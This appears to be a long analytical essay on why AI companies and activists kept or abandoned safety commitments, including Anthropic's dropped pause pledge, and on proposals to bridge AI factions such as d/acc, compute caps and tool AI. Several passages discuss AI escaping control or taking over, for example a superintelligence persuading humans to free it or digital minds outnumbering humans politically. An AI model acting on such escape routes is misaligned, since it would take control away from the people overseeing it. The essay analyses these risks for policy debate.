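An engineer who objects to the next training run can resign, but that is a much greater sacrifice than signing a statement. Since 2025, several people and companies in AI have had to choose between a commitment they had announced and something they wanted to keep, such as money, political influence or their health.

### What a sacrifice can show

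Someone who gives up $1 million to keep a promise has shown that it is worth at least that much to them, but they might still break it for $10 million. Someone who breaks a promise may have been willing to trade it away all along, or may have faced more pressure than almost anyone could bear. A prisoner who renounces his religion under torture, for example, may still hold it sacred. So people who hold a commitment sacred and people who would trade it away for enough in return could each end up keeping it or breaking it.

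| Reason for the commitment | Why they might keep it at great cost | Why they might give way |
|---|---|---|
| Sacred value | They refuse to weigh the cost | The pressure is unbearable, or the choice looks tragic |
| Very strong preference | The cost is below their price | Someone meets their price |
| Instrumental red line | The harm they expect is worse than the cost | The facts change, or keeping the commitment no longer prevents the harm |
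| Bargaining posture | They expect the other side to give in first | The talks end |

To guess why someone acted, an observer also needs to know how the person explained the act and what else they could have done.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required for dangerous abilities that future models might have, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety work fell behind.

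For more than two years, the promise was fairly easy to keep. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, mainly against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and it later described the costs as reasonable. That same month it also narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that too few employees could carry out such a theft to significantly affect the risk.

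Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests of dangerous abilities had proved ambiguous, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, let alone convince other companies or governments. Governments had meanwhile come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Anthropic also thought that one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards the most capable models would need. Its example was a security standard for stopping the world's most capable hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible".

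Anthropic's main argument in the policy itself was that the danger to the world depends on all developers together, so if a careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Suppose Anthropic's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 6. If Anthropic pauses and its rivals take its customers, speed up and add 9 points instead, the total rises from 8 to 9, but if they add only 7, it falls to 7. The argument therefore depends on how much a pause would help rivals, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

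People with an instrumental red line reason in this way. Yudkowsky once made a similar argument about rivals and later gave it up.

Commercial pressure could also explain the change. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member compared the old rule to tying the company "to the mast", as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not follow the Sirens' song.

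A critic could answer that companies are right to bind themselves in advance. Anthropic knew in 2023 that its rivals might not stop, and a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is hard. But a binding promise also prevents a company from adapting to circumstances it did not expect, which is roughly how Anthropic described its position. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise from an AI company worthless.

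Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its main competitors can make such arguments for their own models, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. It decides for itself whether either condition applies, and it can change the conditions. Anthropic published three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

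Anthropic rewrote its policy before it reached the higher levels, so nobody can know whether it would have kept its original promise there. Its conduct resembles that of the negotiators Tenbrunsel and colleagues described, who stand on principle as long as they lose little by it. It would also fit a company that sincerely came to believe that pausing unilaterally would make the world less safe.

### Accelerationist investors and President Trump

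Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz announced in July 2024 that they would support Donald Trump for president, partly because they thought Joe Biden's administration was hostile to AI and cryptocurrency start-ups. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. But he also imposed tariffs on most imports, cut research funding, and introduced a $100,000 fee for many new visas for skilled foreign workers, all of which could slow AI down. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argued that the accelerationists had badly damaged their own cause. ("Decel" is their insult for someone who slows technology down.)

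In 2026 the government also began to take more interest in the models themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI would let officials evaluate their new systems before release. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. His administration did not publish the framework, and in September advocacy groups asked him to do so in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

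Anyone who thinks that slowing AI at all is murder should object to a review that could delay a release. An accelerationist who weighs consequences could tolerate Trump's reviews and tariffs because he opposed a general slowdown and another president might have been stricter. Investors also have reasons unrelated to AI to stay loyal. They care about taxes and cryptocurrency, and they can lose influence by publicly criticising a president. An election is also a poor test of a sacred value because voters choose between whole packages of policies, so even Ruth would probably have to vote for someone who disappointed her about AI.

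### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes four things each company should have: strong internal controls on its models, a dedicated team to run those controls, an outside auditor to check that they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

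When they met Trump's officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold the first board reviews by then. The controls should, among other things, ensure that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

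Signing required little of the companies, though it looks like a large concession from an industry that accelerationists had urged to resist such commitments. Deutscher notes that the companies already followed several of the practices. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline. None of the four terms commits a company to delay a model if its auditor finds a problem.

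The accord was also vague enough for people with different aims to support it. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, called it only "a start". David Sacks, an investor who raised money for Trump in 2024 and later advised him on AI, treated it as an already complete success. Some signers may have hoped to discourage Congress from passing stricter rules after a series of alarming safety failures. If an auditor warns a week before launch that a profitable model is unsafe, outsiders will learn much more from the company's response than from its signature.

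### Hunger strikes outside AI companies

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build ever more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's office in London a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week because of his health, while Reichstadter continued for about a month. Neither company agreed to their demands.

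A hunger strike is good evidence of how strongly someone feels, but people can go to that extreme for a moderate demand, as Trazzi did. He wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. That promise would have required almost nothing of DeepMind unless its rivals agreed, and it is similar in form to the promises about competitors that Anthropic put in its policy five months later. Semafor reported in February that the heads of both companies had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, but Trazzi's demand did not require any company to slow down alone.

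Going a month without food isn't proof of a sacred value either, since someone with Owen's fears could reasonably consider it a small sacrifice for lowering the risk. Reichstadter was also an experienced protester who had climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Some people are more willing than others to suffer for their beliefs, and someone equally convinced but less willing might write to a senator instead.

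### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In his resignation post, he accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His complaint, as Chivers (2026) summarised it in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, was that Anthropic believed it was the only responsible laboratory and was therefore racing to reach superintelligence first. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had given up his equity to leave. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reported that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

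Suppose those options would have been worth $1 million. Coxon could have worked two more months, resigned with the money and given all of it to a campaign for a ban. Someone who cared only about results might well have done that, so his early departure could mean he thought continuing to help was wrong, whatever the money could achieve.

But leaving early may also have been the most effective thing to do. If he thought the danger was urgent, two months mattered. People are also more likely to believe a warning from someone who has given up a fortune to make it, and Axios reported that his post drew more than 110 million views. The reason he gave Mills was also about consequences: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His refusal sounds more like Owen's than Ruth's, though he has shown only that his options weren't worth enough to make him stay.

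Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon's warning. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. He kept his job, perhaps because he believes he can do more about the danger from inside the company. If he is right, giving up his job would make things worse. So the fact that Coxon left and Hubinger stayed doesn't show that Hubinger was less principled.

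### The statement that both sides signed

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company has weakened its safety pledges and call it "not a safe AI company". Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the following evening.

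Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI, signed the MisAnthropic Statement, as did the leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI and the founder of effective accelerationism, Guillaume Verdon. *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, one of the organisers, as saying that the signers "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance serves the greater good.

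Verdon and Soares could both object to that dominance without changing their other views. Verdon distrusts central control by governments or companies, and Soares has good reason to condemn any company for hurrying.

Some of the wording also lets people agree for opposite reasons. The signers accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist could take to mean that a large company wants rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The Center for AI Safety itself complained that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills. In October the press had obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected to its terms as someone who wants stronger rules.

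Nobody had to give up a commitment in order to sign the statement. It does not call for a pause, a ban or faster development, and some signers run AI companies. The statement is good evidence that people from hostile camps can unite against an opponent, but only weak evidence that they could agree on a policy.

Verdon's signature reveals a little more, because someone who held speed sacred could not easily condemn a company for racing, and Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) put the race in its headline. Perhaps Verdon cares more about who controls AI than about how quickly it arrives, or perhaps he disliked Anthropic enough to overlook a clause he disagreed with. If he and Soares were asked to support the same law against self-improving AI, at least one of them would probably have to compromise.

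### Why companies might bend more easily

In most of these cases, companies changed or softened their commitments while individuals made sacrifices to keep theirs. This may reflect a real difference between companies and individuals. Directors can rewrite a policy without feeling they have betrayed themselves, and investors expect them to consider the cost. The employees who care most about a promise may also leave when the company breaks it, so those who remain are more willing to compromise. A company also has more to lose, since a long pause could destroy its business, while a researcher who resigns can usually find another job.

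In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused the Pentagon's demand to lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, an objection that better technology could remove, but he called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values, which sounds more like a matter of principle. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an often critical essay, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking some stands at substantial cost.

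OpenAI also seemed to accept a cost in September, when Altman said it would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu noted that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it could afford to wait. Some individuals, including Yudkowsky, have changed their minds.

The larger problem is that these cases are not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 employees of AI companies share Coxon's fears and five resign. All five may appear in the news, while hardly anyone writes about the 995 who stay, so readers would get the impression that worried employees quit. News about companies has the opposite bias, because a broken promise makes a better story than one kept for another year.

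Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because its rivals would carry on. If that was the only reason, it should welcome a law that made it and its rivals pause together. Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing frontier AI development, but the draft bill Anthropic circulated left his ideas out. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the ideas were so new that it was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy.

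## Defensive accelerationism and other proposals to bridge the camps

A law that made every AI company pause together might suit Anthropic, but it would offer accelerationists nothing except delay. In November 2023, a month after Andreessen published his manifesto, Vitalik Buterin proposed a programme that would give them something to build. Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, the network behind one of the largest cryptocurrencies, calls it defensive accelerationism (d/acc). It means speeding up technologies that favour defence and decentralisation over attack and concentrated power.

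In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does great harm. But he thought its direction mattered as well as its speed, and that companies pursuing profit would not automatically choose the right direction. He thanked Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Nate Soares of MIRI for their feedback. The two disagreed strongly about AI, and giving feedback doesn't mean that either endorsed the essay.

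### Why the balance of attack and defence matters

Some technologies make it easier to harm people, and others make it easier for people to protect themselves. Buterin thinks a world where defence is easy is freer as well as safer. His favourite example is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He thinks this has been possible partly because its mountains are hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people look for a strong protector, who may then rule them permanently.

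The same reasoning applies within a country. If scientists can make a vaccine quickly, a government has less reason to force people to stay at home. If computers are hard to hack, the police have less reason to spy on everyone who uses one.

| Kind of defence | Main threats | What Buterin would speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, solar power, and tools for living without long supply chains |
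| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, cheap tests, and vaccines that ordinary medical facilities can make |
| Cyber | Hackers, whom everyone can recognise as attackers | Secure chips, safer operating systems and cryptography |
| Information | Falsehoods and scams, where people may disagree about who is attacking | Community Notes, prediction markets and software that warns of fraud |

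Community Notes lets users of X attach corrections to posts. It displays the notes that people across the political spectrum find helpful, so one party can't push through a correction by outnumbering the other. The cryptography includes zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. For example, a voter could prove that she is a citizen and has not voted yet without revealing who she is.

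Several partial defences can together stop an outbreak. Suppose each person with a new virus would normally infect 2.5 others. If better ventilation cuts transmission by 40 percent, the number falls to 1.5. If masks or staying at home after a positive test then cut transmission by another 40 percent, it falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. Without either measure, one case would lead to more than 9,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection.

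### What people have funded and built

In 2021 a large windfall of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, paid for an organisation called Balvi. It has funded research on germ-killing ultraviolet light, air monitoring in India and Sri Lanka, very cheap tests, and vaccines, on condition that the work be open source. A second essay, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), reported the use of zero-knowledge proofs in government identity schemes and progress on vaccines whose designs anyone can check.

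The idea has also attracted a following. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) describes a one-day summit on themes from biological defence to longevity. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin on its podcast, mentions a "def/acc" programme at Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies.

It is hard to know how much of this Buterin's essays caused. Twitter launched Community Notes, under another name, nearly three years before he wrote about d/acc. He admits that the leading projects in most of these fields are proprietary, which makes it harder to win the public's trust. Nobody can yet test any of these defences against an AI far more capable than people.

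### Tools that serve both sides, and attackers that think

One objection to defensive accelerationism is that most tools help attackers as well as defenders. A program that finds security holes in software, for example, helps a company to close them and a thief to exploit them. Buterin replied that people also disagree about which policies increase freedom, without concluding that freedom is a useless idea. He wrote that nuclear weapons clearly favour attackers, while nuclear power favours neither side.

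The reply works for air filters and missiles but less well for AI, because the same general-purpose model can write a patch or a virus. Much then depends on who gets the model first and how fast they can act. A month's head start would help a bank that can update its computers overnight, but not a hospital that takes a year.

The more serious objection is that defence may fail against a superintelligence. In Buterin's examples of solved problems, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, people had years to study the damage and work out a response. A superintelligence might not allow them that time. It could also look for the weakest defence, whereas a virus does not search for the one building with a broken air filter.

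Spreading AI widely might not help either. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that a small lead could grow into a takeover. Suppose one company's AI is 10 percent more capable than its rival's. If both double in ability every year, the lead stays at 10 percent. But suppose each AI designs its own successor, so that its growth rate rises in proportion to its ability. By the time the rival's AI is ten times as capable as it was at the start, the leader's will be eleven times as capable as the rival's.

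Buterin largely accepted this objection in 2023. He wrote that no group of people using tools by hand could match an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. He didn't expect people to keep such an AI as a servant, either. He argued that if you were legally the slave of an eight-year-old, you could probably talk the child into signing a paper freeing you. He also didn't want benevolent machines to take charge, because people would then be little more than pets. He hoped people would eventually merge with AI, first through brain implants and perhaps later by uploading their minds.

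### Liability and a limit on computing power

Critics in the AI safety community told Buterin that his programme would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that it might be only three years away. He called this the most compelling argument against his essay. In the 2025 essay, he named two measures he would support if the critics were right.

The milder measure is liability, which would make people pay for the harm their AI systems do. He would start with users, because they decide what to do with a system, and extend it to the companies that offer or develop AI. He also suggested charging the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over. A laboratory that had to pay if an AI hijacked its DNA-making machines would have a strong reason to secure them.

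Liability works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. The threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence if the harm would bankrupt the company many times over, and none if nobody would survive to sue. Buterin conceded that liability would not constrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

His stronger measure is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years if AI starts to behave dangerously. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if it received a signature every week from each of three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every machine, so no government could shut down its rivals' data centres and keep its own running. Any one of the bodies, though, could stop the world's most powerful AI by refusing to sign, which might reassure Owen but would horrify Andreessen.

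If the computing power available to developers, counting improvements in their methods, grows fourfold each year, a 90 percent cut would return them to the level of about 20 months earlier, and a 99 percent cut to about 40 months earlier. Buterin called both measures stopgaps, because he expects that within five years a laptop will do what only a supercomputer can do today. That seems pessimistic, since at fourfold growth a laptop would take a little over eight years to catch up if a supercomputer is 100,000 times as powerful. On either estimate, the limit would only give people more time to build defences.

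Buterin seems to have become more worried since. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reported in November that he backed slowing the race to build AI data centres. Later that month, in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticised a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under this plan, safety-conscious companies would get as far ahead as possible, then pause together when AI was about to become dangerous. They would use their lead to make one system safe and release it just before less careful companies caught up.

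Buterin objected that people who only want their own country to dominate AI would do much the same, since they also think they are the good guys. He warned that if several laboratories followed the plan, they could end up racing one another. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes his alternatives, including distributing defensive AI tools widely and dividing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) among several countries so that no organisation holds them all.

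The two men may disagree less than this suggests. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause by everyone, including governments. Buterin wrote in 2025 that any limits should apply to everyone equally. They mainly disagree about what careful companies should do if that fails.

### Building AI only as tools

Buterin also wants developers to build AI as tools for now, but he sees this as a stage on the way to merging with machines. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, puts tools at the centre of his plan. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly intelligent, but it can do only one thing and doesn't act independently. A self-driving car acts independently,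 but only on roads. Aguirre would let developers build systems that are strong in one or two of these qualities, but would use limits on computing power and strict liability to stop them from combining all three.

Limiting AI to tools would preserve many of its medical and scientific benefits without creating a rival to humanity. The main objection is that tools tend to turn into agents. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2012 that AI could work like a map program, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. The writer Gwern Branwen replied a few years later that agents would win out over tools because they are more useful. A clinic that has to approve every prescription will be slower than one whose AI sends them itself, and the leading companies now sell agents for this reason.

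A ban on agents would also be hard to enforce. Anyone with a sufficiently general tool can turn it into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries that step out. Regulators would therefore have to limit how general and intelligent the tools were, and some of the promised cures might depend on those qualities.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that every plan he knows of for superintelligence either hands control to AIs or is at least as bad as doing so, and that the alternative is not to build it.

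### Paretotopia

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, is more hopeful about abundance. He uses "Paretotopia" for a future in which advanced technology makes nearly everyone so much better off that they gain more by cooperating than by fighting over shares. The name refers to what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

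Suppose two countries each have a wealth of 1, and AI could multiply their combined wealth by a thousand. If they share it equally, each gets 1,000. If they fight, the winner gets 1,999 and the loser keeps 1. People usually value an extra dollar less as they get richer, so suppose each tenfold increase in wealth is worth one point. Sharing is then worth 3 points, winning 3.3 and losing 0. A country should fight only if its chance of winning is above 91 percent. If AI only doubled their combined wealth, to 4, sharing would give each country 2 and winning would give 3. A 63 percent chance of winning would then be enough to justify fighting.

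Drexler's argument depends on people caring less about each further gain. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy minds may value a second galaxy as much as the first. To that person, 1,999 units of resources are worth nearly twice as much as 1,000, and fighting for the larger amount makes sense whenever the odds of winning are better than even, no matter how rich everyone becomes.

Wealth can also grow for everyone at once, but giving AIs the final authority to govern takes it away from people, however comfortable they are. Promises of abundance may anger people like Ruth, as offers of money angered the absolutists whom Ginges and colleagues surveyed.

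### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord described another kind of bargain in his 2015 paper *Moral Trade*. Suppose one person cares most about animals and another about poverty. The person who cares about poverty agrees to stop eating meat if the other gives money to the poor. Each gives up something they value less, and both think the world is better as a result.

A successionist and Owen could make a similar bargain. They have to decide whether to delay superintelligence for a century, and whether to let machines inherit the future after that. Suppose each has 100 points to divide between these questions. The successionist assigns 5 to avoiding the delay and 95 to keeping succession possible. Owen assigns 90 to the delay and 10 to ruling out succession. If they tossed a coin to decide who got their way on both, each could expect 50 points. If they agree to a delay that leaves succession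 possible, the successionist gets 95 and Owen gets 90.

Ord pointed out that each side in a moral trade has to trust that the other will keep its promise, and that it would not have done the same thing anyway. A successionist who expects superintelligence to take a century gives up nothing by agreeing to wait. A company might announce a plan to replace humanity so that somebody would pay it to stop. Owen can't bind his great-grandchildren, who could rule out succession as soon as the century was over.

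Moral trade also seems badly suited to sacred values. It appeals to people because each side gives up only something it values little, but the absolutists in Ginges and colleagues' study softened when their opponents gave up something precious. Ruth is unlikely to accept a future she considers wrong if successionists offer only a delay they hardly mind.

### Giving digital minds 99.99 percent

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), the most detailed proposal for sharing the future with machines, compares three ways of dividing all resources: people get everything, "super-beneficiaries" get everything, or super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent and people get 0.01 percent.

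The table scores each division from 0 to 100 under three ways of valuing the future. The total welfare scores are based on the assumption that digital minds get 1,000 times as much well-being as people do from the same resources. The score of 90 for ordinary human interests is Shulman and Bostrom's estimate.

| Division | Total welfare | Ordinary human interests | Humans must stay in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
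| All to humans | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| All to digital minds | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 99.99 percent to digital minds, 0.01 percent to humans | 99.99 | 90 or more | 0 |

Someone who values total welfare in proportion to resources loses almost nothing under the split, and should prefer it even to a 99.98 percent chance of digital minds getting everything.

People would do well too, because the whole would be so large. The Virgo Supercluster has about 10^13 stars, so 0.01 percent of it is a billion stars, or one for every eight people alive today. Whether that is worth 90 percent of having them all depends on how quickly people stop caring about getting more stars. If all its stars were like the Sun, the supercluster would produce about 10^26 times as much energy as people use now, and the human share would produce 10^22 times as much. If each tenfold increase counts equally, the human share is worth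 22/26, or about 85 percent, of the whole. But most people would surely care less about the last few increases than the first, so Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 90 percent is believable.

The split would not satisfy someone who believes humans must stay in charge. The digital minds would have 9,999 times as many resources as humans do and could overrule them, so human independence would depend on the digital minds' goodwill. A larger share for humans would not necessarily help, because people who owned 90 percent of the stars would still not be in charge if an AI made their laws. Ruth would also give a score of zero to every division that includes digital minds, because she objects to their existence rather than to what they own.

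It is also unclear who would enforce the split. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that the split is harder to keep stable than to describe. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, so they would soon outnumber people in any election. If both groups received the same basic income, the number of digital minds could grow until the payment was too small for a human to live on.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest safeguarding the arrangement by creating a large majority of digital minds that want to honour it and that design their successors to want the same. But if each generation had a one in a thousand chance of abandoning the arrangement, the chance of it lasting 1,000 generations would be about 37 percent, and digital generations could be very short. Shulman and Bostrom also worried that it might be wrong to design minds to consent.

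Once the digital minds existed, a simple utilitarian who had made the bargain would have a reason to break it and give them the last billion stars as well. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged this implication, but they favoured compromise partly because any moral theory might be mistaken. That doubt might persuade some utilitarians to keep the bargain, but perhaps not those who were certain of their theory.

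AI Frontiers dismisses the human share as a "terrarium" and objects that nobody can control outcomes so precisely. "Terrarium" is an unfair description of a billion stars, unless the complaint is about who rules. The objection about control is much stronger, because an error that took 0.01 percent of the digital minds' resources would hardly affect them, but one that took the same amount from people would leave them with nothing.

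### How each family might respond

Nobody appears to have asked members of each family about all five proposals, so the answers in this table are predictions based on what they have said. The table separates transhumanists from effective accelerationists, and supporters of a conditional prohibition from absolutist opponents of AGI, because their demands differ.

| Family and fixed demand | d/acc | Tool AI | Paretotopia | Moral trade | 99.99 percent division |
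|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists: nobody may slow AI | Accept with conditions: no limit on computing power | Refuse: it restricts what AI can become | Accept: they want growth | Accept with conditions: they keep their speed | Accept with conditions: nobody delays AI to arrange it |
| Transhumanists: people must be free to outgrow their biology | Accept: Buterin hopes people will merge with AI | Accept with conditions: the tools can still extend life and enhance people | Accept: wealth would pay for enhancement | Accept with conditions: enhancement stays legal | Accept with conditions: people may become digital minds themselves |
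| Successionists: machines must be able to inherit the future | Accept with conditions: human control is temporary | Refuse: AI would remain a tool | Accept with conditions: digital minds share the gains | Accept with conditions: no delay becomes permanent | Accept: it costs them 0.01 percent |
| Religious believers who follow Catholic teaching: no machine may count as a person | Accept with conditions: no uploading | Accept: AI stays a tool | Accept with conditions: the poor benefit and machines get no rights as persons | Accept with conditions: personhood is not for trade | Refuse: it treats machines as humanity's heirs |
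| Supporters of a conditional prohibition: no superintelligence until it is safe | Accept with conditions: the limit lasts until researchers solve the safety problem | Accept: it avoids the main danger | Accept with conditions: safety comes first | Accept: they can give way on what happens after that | Accept with conditions: someone can prove the minds will keep the deal |
| Absolutist opponents: nobody may ever build AGI | Refuse: it leaves a path to superintelligence | Accept with conditions: no tool becomes general | Refuse if AGI produces the wealth | Refuse: the ban is not for trade | Refuse: such minds should not exist |

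Individuals will differ from the family of views they belong to. A successionist who follows the evolutionary argument may see no reason to leave people even 0.01 percent, and an Anglican or a Hindu may object less to uploading than the Vatican does.

No proposal suits everyone. Tool AI appeals to most people who want humans to stay in charge, but not to successionists and accelerationists. The 99.99 percent division appeals to nearly the opposite groups. Paretotopia meets the least resistance, but it leaves open who would govern. D/acc meets almost as little, partly because people can agree on air filters and secure computers without agreeing on what they are for. It also lets people keep disagreeing about whether to merge with machines.

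People who disagree only about risk can work together to reduce it. An accelerationist who wants longer lives, for example, could help pay for the safety research that might meet the conditions for lifting a ban.

Optimists and pessimists can also agree in advance to a slowdown that takes effect only if a specified danger appears. Suppose governments put in place the means to impose Buterin's limit on computing power, but agree to impose it for 18 months if, and only if, independent tests show that an AI is trying to escape human control. An optimist who puts the chance of such a result at 2 percent expects an average delay of 11 days, while a pessimist who puts it at 60 percent expects 11 months. Their disagreement makes the agreement easier to reach, because the optimist expects to lose little time and the pessimist expects to gain a lot. They would still have to agree on the tests and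 on who runs them, and someone who regards any slowdown as murder might refuse to sign.

No test could settle a disagreement over whether humans should remain. Ruth and a successionist might both come to believe that a machine was safe, conscious and far happier than any person. The successionist would then want to hand the future over to it, and Ruth would still want it not to exist. They could agree to wait until researchers knew more, but their disagreement would become urgent once the machine was ready.
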